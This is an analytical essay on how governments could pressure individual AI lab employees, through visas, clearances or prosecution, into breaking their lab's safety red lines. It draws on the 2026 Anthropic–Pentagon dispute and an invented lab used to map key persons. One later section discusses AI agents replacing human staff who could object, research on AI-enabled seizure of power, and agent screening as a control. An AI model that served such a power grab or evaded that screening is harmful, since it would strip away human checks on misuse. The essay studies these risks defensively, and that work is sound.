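# State pressure on individual AI lab employees and what it does to safety commitments

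## How a lab's promise comes to depend on its staff

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known. These companies sell the use of their models to firms, governments and the public. A safety commitment is a lab's public promise about how it will build, test, release or restrict its models to address their dangers. The law now requires some of these commitments. A California law in force since January 2026 requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, disclose their assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents within fifteen days, according to Business Law Today's *Show Me Your System Cards*. Much of the rest is voluntary and often appears in usage policies, the terms a customer accepts before using a model.

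A red line is a lab's safety commitment to refuse a particular use or act, no matter what it is offered or threatened with. One example is a promise never to supply a model for mass surveillance of a country's own citizens. A promise to test every model for its usefulness to bioterrorists is a safety commitment but not a red line, because the lab may still release the model afterward.

A lab's red line sometimes depends almost entirely on the people who keep it. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described one such case in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's language model, has three layers of protection: training that shapes its behavior, monitoring that can detect and sometimes interrupt harmful use, and a usage policy. In the version for national security customers, the monitor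 only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see, and it cannot interrupt use. The company's ban on two military uses was therefore only a contractual limit, and it held for as long as someone at Anthropic refused to sign it away. Staff also affect what each new model will refuse. Anthropic cannot update a deployed Claude like ordinary software, so staff must train a replacement, and whoever decides how to train it has a large say in its refusals.

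A government that wants a lab to drop a safety promise can pressure the company or the employees the promise depends on. State leverage is a government's power to grant or withhold something an employee values, such as a residence permit, a security clearance or freedom from prosecution, in order to change what the employee or the employer does.

### A company and an employee as targets

A large lab can fight state pressure in court. *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $16.29 billion in the first six months of 2026. When the Pentagon sent it formal notice of a blacklisting that March, the company filed two lawsuits within five days and won an injunction in one of them by the end of the month. The docket in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse) lists briefs supporting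 the company from 149 former judges, retired senior officers, civil-liberties groups and trade associations. The court that refused it emergency relief in April saw the danger to the company as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm".

Suppose an engineer at the same company is in the country on a work visa and has a mortgage and children in a local school. She has no legal department. She may run out of savings before a lawsuit ends, and publicity that wins a company sympathy may put off her next employer. She can also end the pressure at any moment by giving in. Customers, rivals and staff tend to find out when a lab drops a red line, but when an engineer stops objecting in review meetings, her colleagues may just assume she has changed her mind.

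### The Anthropic dispute

The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) is the clearest case so far of state pressure on a lab's red line. The government applied that pressure to the company.

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's usage policy for military work prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans throughout this period. Before the dispute, no one at the Pentagon had treated those limits as a security risk.

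In the fall of 2025, Pentagon officials told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow the military "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended both in emails to Under Secretary Emil Michael, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible in surveillance. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier. On January 9, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language.

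Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on February 27. He said that if Anthropic had not agreed by then, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that shuts a supplier out of sensitive government systems. Or it might instead use the Defense Production Act to treat the company as essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

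The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. He wrote that if the company was not helpful during that period, he would use the full power of the presidency, with "major civil and criminal consequences to follow". A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic, including non-military business. Within hours OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal, which made its models available for all lawful purposes. The Next Web's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the Pentagon* (2026) notes that Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior hardware executive at OpenAI, resigned over the deal, saying that surveillance and lethal autonomy deserved more deliberation than they got.

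Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3, and Anthropic received it on March 4. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had used two statutes, so the litigation was split between two courts. The older statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, lets the secretary exclude a supplier when "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Anthropic challenged its designation under that statute, along with the president's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors, before Judge Lin in San Francisco. The other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, has a broader definition, and only the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit can hear challenges under it.

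On March 26 Lin blocked the measures before her, and on August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that officials had punished the company for its public criticism, had denied it a hearing beforehand and had gone beyond what § 3252 allows. Their whole justification was a four-page memorandum by Michael, which warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during operations. Lin relied on how poorly this stated fear matched the officials' own behavior. The government did not rebut evidence that Anthropic cannot reach a deployed model, and its lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to declare the company essential. Officials kept negotiating with it afterward, and by April they were discussing work with its newer model, Mythos.

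Administration officials gave conflicting messages about Anthropic after that ruling. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said "We trust Anthropic", and a day later Michael posted that the company was still a designated supply chain risk (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

On September 25, 2026, the D.C. Circuit voted 2–1 to uphold the designation under the 2018 act. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product under the act without any bad motive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the central line, that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic argued that it has no kill switch. Katsas answered that the company shapes each new version through training and that the Pentagon cannot keep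 using an old one forever. He found any failure to give advance notice harmless because Anthropic had since presented its objections to the secretary, who rejected them.

Katsas disagreed entirely with Lin on free speech. In his opinion, which Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints in part, he accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech and that the exclusion had really harmed the company, but he found no causal link between the advocacy and the exclusion. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon took no action against it in 2024 and 2025 and gave it contracts. Talks continued after Amodei published a long essay on the subject in January 2026. Officials acted only after the company finally refused the contract term.

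Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the verbs around it, such as "sabotage", and concluded that Congress meant deceptive and intentionally subversive acts, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Since she thought the statute gave Hegseth no such power, she did not reach the speech question. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that had backed Anthropic in court, sided with her in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), arguing that the ruling leaves any vendor with open licensing terms exposed.

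The two decisions can stand together, though awkwardly. Katsas wrote that his court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute. The designation under the 2018 act therefore remains, while Lin's ruling still blocks the other designation, the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted that the full court would probably take it up, since it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

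### The Pentagon's case

Government lawyers deny retaliation. They told Lin that no speech was at issue and that the Pentagon would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had refused the term privately. They also pointed out that officials kept negotiating after the company spoke publicly, which would be odd if its statements were the grievance. Lin took the continued negotiations as a sign that officials meant to punish the company in public and then quietly make a deal. Her reading fits the March 4 email better, but Katsas's timeline is hard to dismiss because Anthropic had received contracts and no penalties during years of advocacy.

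The argument about who should decide deserves a fair hearing whatever Hegseth's motives were. Elected officials and the commanders under them, not software vendors, answer for military operations. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over those operations. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time for an exception to a red line. He also cited an Anthropic executive's question to a contractor about Claude's part in a sensitive operation abroad. Press accounts that Anthropic submitted to the D.C. Circuit identify the operation as the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the blacklisting that the company did not object to that use. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the court majority's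 concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank friendly to the administration, made the point with more restraint than the officials had. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he wrote that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but an AI vendor that reserves control over lawful military uses leaves commanders unsure what they have bought.

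These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy from someone else. Lin agreed that it may choose its own vendor. Amodei had offered to help with the move, and in his public refusal he accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. But the same reasons are much weaker grounds for forbidding a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude for its payroll. The dispute looks like pressure because the measure reaches that far.

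### Telling enforcement from leverage

Governments have good reasons to vet and sometimes prosecute people who work on powerful technology, so hardship to an employee does not by itself prove that the government is using leverage. A measure is ordinary enforcement when it is based on the person's own conduct, and leverage when it is based on the employer's position or the person's speech.

Retaliation law offers a test for whether an official's action against an employee depends on her employer's refusal to sign the contract or on her public speech. Following the Supreme Court's decision in *Hartman v. Moore* (2006), Lin asked first whether protected speech was a substantial motive for the measures. Once Anthropic had shown that it was, the government had to prove that it *would* have done the same without the wish to retaliate, not just that it *could* have. For an employee, the question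 is whether the official would still have acted if everything in her file were the same but her employer had signed the contract and she had never spoken in public. If so, the action is enforcement, even if it is harsh; otherwise it is leverage, even if the official can cite a valid legal ground.

Whether an act counts as leverage under the test therefore doesn't depend on whether it is legal. Katsas held that the exclusion was based on Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, so the speech claim failed. That refusal was the company's act, not that of an engineer who works there. If an official revoked her visa over it, the official would be using leverage, whether or not she had a speech claim. A chief executive's case is harder because the refusal is partly his own act. It still seems right to treat a lawful refusal to sell as the employer's position, because otherwise the person most directly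 responsible for holding a red line would have the least protection under the test.

A case reported in 2026 is a clear example of a charge over an employee's own alleged conduct. The Justice Department charged an OpenAI engineer with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. According to Bot Mutiny, prosecutors allege that the engineer hid a recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The defense has asked the public to withhold judgment. The alleged act would be the same offense at a bank. Even if the allegation is false, a mistaken prosecution would not by itself be leverage on OpenAI.

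This mixed case is invented. An engineer's visa file contains a real error, an unreported change of workplace, which immigration officers have known about for a year. Nine days after her employer refuses a Pentagon demand, they move to revoke her visa. The error is her own conduct or her employer's, but the timing suggests leverage. How the same office treated the same error at other companies that season would settle the question. If it was revoking visas everywhere, this is ordinary enforcement that came at a bad time. If others got a letter asking for a corrected form, the harsher penalty she faces is leverage, even though the error was real. Lin drew on similar evidence: years of earlier tolerance, the timing, officials' public statements, and the procedures they skipped. The engineer would have trouble getting most of this evidence, since the agency holds the files needed for a comparison.

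### What has happened to staff so far

On the public record, the pressure in the Anthropic dispute targeted the company, as did all three measures that Lin reviewed. Her findings of fact mention no employee who lost a visa or a clearance, or faced a charge, because of the two red lines. The president threatened the company with criminal consequences, but the findings describe no prosecution that followed. The closest documented step to pressure on staff is an export-control letter from June 2026, which concerns the separate issue of access by nationality.

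Officials made the quarrel personal. Hegseth accused Amodei by name of duplicity, and the president called the people at Anthropic "Leftwing nut jobs". Curi reported in September that personality differences under Amodei's leadership had contributed to the conflict, and that the company was giving co-founder Tom Brown a larger role in its dealings with the White House. The company was choosing a better envoy, but the change may also be a small example of a government's displeasure influencing who speaks for a lab, although nothing in Curi's report shows that anyone demanded it.

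The remaining evidence shows only that people fear such pressure. In its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic warned investors of possible "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel", and AI workers at several companies told Lin's court that the blacklisting would chill professional debate. Lawyers draft risk warnings broadly to cover what might happen. Anthropic's warning is evidence that the company takes the possibility seriously, but not that any official has acted on it. The lack of recorded cases is only modestly reassuring, because an employee who gives in to pressure privately leaves nothing for a court or a reporter to find.

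## Finding the people whose consent or silence matters

An employee can give in without anyone noticing, so a lab that waits for recorded cases will learn too late which of its safety commitments were weak. The lab can instead take one commitment and list its key persons, meaning the employees, directors and trustees whose act, signature or silence is enough, alone or with a few others, to break it.

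Each commitment needs its own list of people whose consent or silence matters. A promise to test every model for its usefulness to bioterrorists depends on the testers and on whoever sets the release date, while a promise about surveillance depends more on who signs government contracts. Rank is a poor guide to who belongs on either list, because a junior engineer may be able to switch off the filter that enforces the surveillance promise, while a head of marketing may have no way of breaking it.

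### Four roles

Some key persons hold a decision right, the formal power to approve, block or carry out a given act inside a lab. They are usually the chief executive, the directors and any trustees. A government could press them to sign a contract, change a vote or resign in favor of someone more willing. It isn't always obvious who belongs in this group. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's filing to sell shares, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the founders will largely run Anthropic through a special share. Together with the employees, they can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps govern the company, but the trust takes over once enough founders leave. A founder's resignation could therefore matter more than her vote, and the trustees may eventually become the most important people in the group.

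Other employees carry out the lab's decisions and have access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), its safeguards or the systems that deliver it to customers. Most of them have no say over the red line, but their access is enough to break it. An engineer under pressure could turn off a filter for one customer, or hand over a copy of the weights, which the recipient could then run without the lab's monitoring. An employee who picks training examples could choose ones that make the next model refuse fewer requests.

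The people who write and sign risk reports certify what dangers staff found in a model and what they did about them. Under state pressure, a writer could omit a test result, or a signer could sign a report he does not believe. Neither act crosses a red line, but each can keep directors and regulators from learning that someone else has crossed one.

Finally, a government needs only silence from the people who would tell outsiders about a breach. They include any employee who would notice one and take it to a regulator or a reporter, as well as outside evaluators. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to embed evaluators from several organizations, with access comparable to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. The plan would add people to this group whose salaries the lab does not pay, although a government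 can pressure them too.

Someone at the lab may also control what the evaluators can publish. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the nonprofit evaluator METR agreed to let Anthropic redact non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep confidential information from helping other developers. That is an ordinary commercial reason, but a government could press whoever approves such redactions to remove a paragraph for a different reason, so that person belongs on the list. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, which makes it harder to omit something secretly but doesn't restore the missing text.

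### One red line at an invented lab

Larkfield is an invented lab with 800 employees. Its red line is never to supply a model for mass surveillance of a country's own citizens. We can start looking for the key people by asking how an agency could end up using a Larkfield model for such surveillance.

The chief executive alone can sign any government contract worth less than $100 million. Larger contracts also need the votes of three of the five directors, and three trustees can replace directors by majority vote, so nine people have a say in a large contract. But an agency that splits a large contract into contracts below that threshold needs only the chief executive's approval.

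Even if the contract forbids surveillance, any one of nine people at the lab could make it possible. Five engineers can each switch off the surveillance filter for a single customer. Three others can each copy the weights out of the secure cluster. The head of fine-tuning, the later training that shapes what a model refuses, can order weaker refusals in the next version.

One engineer is enough to disable the filter, but the agency would then need everyone who noticed to stay quiet. Two analysts read the usage logs, and an outside evaluator sees whatever they pass on. Ten people on the fine-tuning team would see any change to the training examples. Two authors write a quarterly risk report, which the head of safety signs. The need for silence protects the filter less than it appears to, because the evaluator has nothing to report if both analysts keep quiet, and the head of safety may sign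 a false report in good faith.

The list has 34 people, equal to about 4 percent of the staff, though the trustees and the evaluator are not employees. A second pass should note what a government could take from each person. If four of the five filter engineers hold the same kind of work visa, for example, a government could pressure all four with one measure.

| Role | Key persons at Larkfield | What a pressed person could do | How many are enough |
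|---|---|---|---|
| Decide | Chief executive, 5 directors, 3 trustees | Sign, change a vote, resign | 1 for a small contract, 4 for a large one |
| Carry out | 5 filter engineers, 3 people with access to weights, head of fine-tuning | Switch off the filter, hand over weights, weaken refusals | 1 |
| Certify | 2 report authors, head of safety | Omit a finding, sign a false report | 1 author, if nobody checks the omission |
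| Tell outsiders | 2 log analysts, 1 evaluator, 10 fine-tuning staff | Keep quiet | Both analysts for the filter, all 10 staff for retraining |

### Why threatening one person is cheap

A government usually needs no new law or staff to threaten an employee, because it already has an office that handles her visa or clearance, and a hint from that office takes only a phone call. It can also choose its target, so it can pressure whichever of Larkfield's five filter engineers has the most to lose and doesn't have to sway the most stubborn one.

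If the red line protects millions of people from surveillance, its total value may be enormous, but she receives almost none of it and bears the whole punishment if she holds out. The government's pressure therefore has to outweigh only her private reasons for keeping the promise.

A simple condition describes her choice. Let *q* be the probability, as she perceives it, that punishment will follow if she holds out. Let *L* be what the punishment would cost her and *V* what holding out is worth to her, including her self-respect and her standing with colleagues. She gives in when

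*q × L > V*.

Suppose that losing her visa would cost an employee $400,000 in lost pay, a forced house sale and a move abroad, and that she would give up $50,000 to keep her word. She gives in if she thinks the chance of punishment is above one in eight, because her expected loss is then more than $50,000. At one in five, for example, it is $80,000. An official can therefore get her to break her word even if she thinks he probably won't carry out his threat.

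Strictly, *q* is the amount by which giving in lowers her chance of being punished. If she puts the chance of losing her visa at 15 percent if she refuses and 10 percent if she complies, compliance saves her only 5 percent of $400,000, or $20,000, which is too little to make giving in worthwhile. A government that punishes people at random frightens them but gets little obedience. For a threat to work well, an official has to persuade her that he will leave her alone if she complies.

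If she complies, the official has nothing to carry out. *Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) describes a case that shows threats can work this way even on a large scale. In June 2002 the FARC, a Colombian guerrilla group, demanded the resignations of 463 mayors in a campaign that included threats of kidnapping and assassination. Two months later, two mayors were dead and 222 had resigned. León Valencia, a former guerrilla turned analyst, called it "a tremendously cheap and efficient tactic". Losing a visa is far less serious than losing one's life, so half of a lab's staff are unlikely to give in as the mayors did. But more than a hundred mayors resigned for each one killed, which shows that a credible threat may require very little punishment.

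### Silver or lead

"Plata o Plomo?" presents a mathematical model of a pressure group that can both bribe and punish a public official. The title is Spanish for "silver or lead?", the choice between a bribe and a bullet that drug cartels offered Colombian judges and officials. The model counts legal harassment and smear campaigns as punishments alongside violence, which makes it useful for thinking about labs.

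The model has two stages. People first choose between public office, which pays a fixed wage *w*, and a private job, which pays according to their ability. The recruiter hires the ablest applicant. The group then makes the official a single take-it-or-leave-it offer: a bribe *b* if he does it a favor and a punishment *p* if he refuses. He believes both promises. Doing the favor costs him *c*, which may stand for his conscience or his risk of being caught. He accepts if

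*w + b − c ≥ w − p*.

The wage cancels, leaving *b + p ≥ c*. The engineer's condition is the same, except that there is no bribe and the punishment is uncertain, so *p* becomes *q × L* and *c* becomes *V*. If officials also offered her a bribe, such as a faster route to permanent residence worth $20,000 to her, she would give in at a perceived risk of 7.5 percent instead of 12.5 percent.

Dal Bó and colleagues assume that an official is able to accept with probability *γ*. Otherwise he must refuse, either because he is incorruptible or because someone is watching him. The group gains *π* from the favor and chooses *b* and *p* to maximize

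*γ[π − βB(b)] − (1 − γ)ρP(p)*.

*B* and *P* are the costs of delivering a bribe and a punishment. Both start at zero and rise ever more steeply, and *β* and *ρ* measure how hard a country's institutions make each one. The group pays for the bribe when the official accepts and for the punishment only when he refuses. Because a small amount of either costs almost nothing, an active group always uses both, with a bribe and a threat just large enough to add up to *c*.

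An example with invented numbers shows how much difference threats make. Let *c* be 10, let nine in ten officials be able to accept, and let a bribe or a punishment cost the group the square of its size. With bribes alone, the group must offer 10 at a cost of 100, so it leaves officials alone unless the favor is worth at least 100. With threats, its cheapest mix is a bribe of 1 and a punishment of 9. It pays the bribe nine times in ten and carries out the punishment the other time, so it now approaches officials for any favor worth at least 10. If only half of the officials could accept, the group would have to punish far more often. Its cheapest mix would be a bribe of 5 and a punishment of 5, and the favor would have to be worth at least 50.

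The last comparison matters most for a lab. Coercing people with threats takes more resources as more of them are truly unable to comply. One way to make them unable to comply is a threshold rule, which requires at least *k* of *n* people to agree to an act.

The paper's main result is that threats deter able people from taking the job. An official facing an active group ends up with *w − p* whether he refuses and takes the punishment or accepts a bribe that only partly makes up for what the favor costs him, so able people with better private offers stop applying. In the model, cheaper threats therefore lead to more frequent corruption and less able officials. If bribes were the only tool, making them cheaper would not lower officials' ability, because the group would still have to compensate the official in full. When threats are also possible, cheaper bribes can raise or lower officials'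 ability, because groups that were already active threaten less and pay more, but groups that had left officials alone may start using both.

The model fits AI labs imperfectly. In the model, a private group presses a public official and private jobs are free of pressure, whereas here a state presses a private employee, who might escape to a university or a firm abroad. The model also assumes that threats are credible. An American official who spells out a threat may be creating evidence for a retaliation suit, so he is more likely to hint, which lowers *q*. The model doesn't account for anger either, although some people become more stubborn under threat. Amodei, for example, publicly refused the Pentagon the day before its deadline. The model is better at explaining why threats appeal to people who want influence than at predicting how many engineers would give in.

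### How a red line fails without a decision

Larkfield could lose its red line on surveillance without anyone voting to drop it. Suppose the head of fine-tuning waits nine months for a visa renewal, then gives up and takes a job in Toronto. The best candidate to succeed her has heard about the visa and turns the job down. The next best takes it but thinks the red line is naive. One of the two log analysts annoys a government customer with her questions, so her manager moves her to billing fraud to placate the customer. An employee who helps write the risk report, and has his own visa renewal coming up, writes "no significant concerns" where last year he would have described two odd patterns of use. A year later the red line is still on the website, but hardly anyone who would enforce it is left.

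A government may want an employee to leave more than it wants them to obey. Dal Bó and colleagues point out that a threat can be meant to make an official resign, and that punishment can remove him and let in a "better disposed" successor. That was the purpose of the campaign against the mayors. Leaving a lab on principle can have a similar effect. When Caitlin Kalinowski resigned over OpenAI's Pentagon deal, the public learned of her objection, but OpenAI also lost a senior employee who would have raised it inside the company.

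The model's result about applicants applies to a lab when it hires a replacement for a pressed employee. Applicants know what happened to her, and those with good alternatives can most easily stay away. Dal Bó and colleagues give an example from Argentina's economic crisis. In 2002 the head of the central bank, Mario Blejer, asked for legal immunity for its leaders, partly because he was having trouble attracting distinguished professionals to its board. Banks hurt by the central bank's decisions had found it easy to take its regulators to court. Blejer resigned after Congress rejected the proposal. The model leaves out a further problem for labs, which is that the people willing to take an exposed job may be those who care least about the red line. For them *V* is close to zero, so almost any threat would be enough to make them give in.

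Self-censorship is harder to see than a departure. Lawyers call it a chilling effect when people give up lawful acts because they fear punishment, whether or not anyone is punished. This can happen to the engineer without any threat, because *q* in her condition is her own estimate, and a news story about someone else's visa can raise it. The risk report's author may not think of himself as giving in. He may tell himself, sometimes correctly, that the two odd patterns were probably nothing.

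Reassignment is the easiest of these to defend because managers often move people for good reasons. A manager who moves an analyst to please an important customer may never learn that an official had asked the customer's staff to complain. An auditor who examined each step at Larkfield separately would not see a breach. The auditor would have to compare this year's list of key persons with last year's and ask why each name had changed.

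### When AI agents do the staff's work

Lab staff are vulnerable to state pressure, but they are also a check on it. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in 2025 that advanced AI could help a small group seize power over a country. People who attempt a coup have always needed soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, and enough refusals can stop them. If AI systems can do that work, the leaders need far fewer people to agree. The same argument applies to a lab. When Larkfield's head of fine-tuning orders a model's refusals weakened today, ten colleagues see the new training examples, and any of them might stall, object or call a reporter. If AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, prepare the examples and run the training, a government may need to pressure only her.

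Labs have already given agents much of this work. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August 2026 and collaborated with people on more than 90 percent, with about 30,000 agents running at once on its main internal platform (KSL, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*). Claude "leads" when it does most of the work while people give high-level instructions and supervise; it led under 1 percent in February (杨, *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现*). Claude also writes 90 percent of the company's code (Europa Press, *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic*, 2026). At OpenAI, research teams used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*).

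OpenAI writes in *Research acceleration* (2026) that people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. That is reassuring about who makes the decisions, but Davidson and his co-authors are worried about who carries them out. If a government presses a chief executive into dropping a red line, a person has still made the decision. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, leaves the same gap in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* when he writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", meaning AI that builds better AI with nobody watching. A single overseer would meet that requirement, even though a government could easily press one person.

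A better reply is that agents cannot yet do the whole job. Claude was not fully autonomous in any of the work that Anthropic measured. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided but fail 75 percent of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models. A lab that wanted to retrain a model in secret would still need help from some skilled people. It is unclear how long this will last. In an experiment described in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. It matched the human researcher's judgment 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent by April 2026.

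The agents might also serve as a check. An agent has no visa or relatives for a state to threaten, and a lab could train its agents to refuse any task that breaks a published red line and to report the request to the board. Anthropic already screens every action its agents take. KSL reports that the screening blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions in August, or over 21,000 in total. That shows the screening is active, but not that it would stop an order from the company's own leadership. The people who train the agents and write the screening rules can change both, so they would have to be on the list of key persons, probably near the top.

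Whether automation helps or hurts depends on whom it replaces. Each of Larkfield's five filter engineers can break the red line alone. If the lab gave their task to an agent that changes the filter only when two named directors agree, a government would lose five easy targets. On the fine-tuning team, weaker refusals stay secret only if all ten people keep quiet, so replacing them with agents would remove ten possible witnesses. An efficiency review would probably treat the two groups alike because it would count the hours saved without considering who might have objected.

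## Visas, residence and access by nationality

Many of the people who train and supervise AI agents have visas they could lose. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, estimated that as of July 2023 about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States came from abroad or had studied there, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. Far fewer of them could be pressured through a visa, because the estimate includes naturalized citizens and permanent residents. It also includes researchers outside the labs, which do not publish their own figures. Rahman reports that government data show 219 H-1B work visa approvals at Anthropic between fiscal years 2021 and 2026, but some of those workers may have left, and other employees hold different visas.

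A lab can easily have several key persons on the same type of visa, as four of Larkfield's five filter engineers might be. This is called shared exposure, which means that a government can press several key persons with one measure, such as a visa rule.

### How an engineer's stay depends on officials

Suppose one of those four engineers is an Indian citizen who works at Larkfield on an H-1B, the main US visa for skilled workers. She could not petition for it herself, so Larkfield filed a petition with U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services, a branch of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), to employ her in a specific job. An approval lasts up to three years, and she can normally stay for six years in total. She may work for someone else only if the new employer files its own petition.

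A new employer may hesitate over the cost of an H-1B petition. In September 2025 the Trump administration introduced a $100,000 fee on certain petitions. One federal judge upheld it and another threw it out in June 2026. According to *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), court orders were still blocking its collection in late October while the government appealed. The administration has proposed a separate fee of $103,265.

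If she resigns or Larkfield fires her, she has up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, switch to another visa or leave. DHS can shorten this grace period at its discretion in individual cases. The Obama administration created it in a November 2016 rule (Manifest Law, 2026). Before that, a worker who lost her job generally lost her status at once (Seyfarth, 2026). On September 11, 2026, DHS proposed abolishing the grace period. Fragomen, an immigration law firm, lists the H-1B, the L-1 for transfers within a company and the O-1 for people of extraordinary ability among the affected visas. The public could comment on the proposal until November 10 (Jackson Hertogs, *USCIS Proposes Eliminating the Discretionary 60-day Grace Period*, 2026), and the change will take effect only if DHS issues a final rule.

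The proposal matters for safety commitments because it would make quitting much riskier for employees on visas. A citizen who resigns over a broken red line risks her salary. Without a grace period, the Larkfield engineer could be in the country unlawfully the morning after she quit, and she might have to leave and apply for a new visa before she could start another job. She would face the same risk if she were fired, so anyone who could get her fired could also get her out of the country.

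A green card, which gives permanent residence, would free her from Larkfield, but the usual route to it also depends on her employer. Larkfield must first recruit for her job and show the Labor Department that no qualified American worker is available, a step called labor certification, or PERM. The company then files an immigrant petition for her, and she joins a queue for roughly 140,000 employment-based green cards a year. People from any one country can normally receive only about 7 percent of them, so Indians often wait more than a decade. An H-1B worker can extend her stay beyond six years if she is far enough along in this process, so a stalled certification threatens her current job as well as her green card.

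The Labor Department approves most of the applications it decides for permanent employment certification, but it is slow. In the nine months to June 30, 2026, it certified 104,028 applications and denied 3,879, with 120,429 still pending at the end, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Permanent Employment Program Selected Statistics, Fiscal Year (FY) 2026 Q3* (2026). The greater danger is that the department can stop processing all of one employer's applications. In a May release about its suspension of the software company Cloudera, the U.S. Department of Labor (2026) promised to do this to any employer under investigation for possible fraud in the program, so a suspension can come before the investigation ends.

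On October 8 Labor Secretary Keith Sonderling suspended Microsoft, Adobe and six IT services firms from the green card labor program and said the government would reject their pending and new applications. Reuters' *US suspends Microsoft, major IT firms from key green card program* (2026) gives two official grounds: alleged fraud and a wish to encourage the hiring of Americans. Vice President JD Vance said the government would keep Microsoft out of the program until the company showed it would "get serious about putting American workers first" (Haddad, *U.S. suspends Microsoft, Adobe from green card labor program*, 2026).

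If a company faked its search for American workers, suspending it is ordinary enforcement against the company. Vance's condition is closer to leverage, because the government is withholding something employees value in order to change their employer's hiring, and most of those employees presumably had no part in any fraud. His demand has nothing to do with AI safety, but an official who wanted a lab to drop a red line could use the same power if someone had opened an investigation into the lab's applications.

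The engineer's immigration status lets her stay in the country, but she needs a valid visa to return from a trip abroad. If hers has expired, she has to interview for a new one at a US consulate when she visits her parents in Hyderabad, and she may not get it. The State Department now reviews the online presence of every H-1B applicant and tells applicants to make their social media profiles public, as Rahman reports. The secretary of state can also revoke a visa at any time, which makes its holder deportable even if she has followed every rule.

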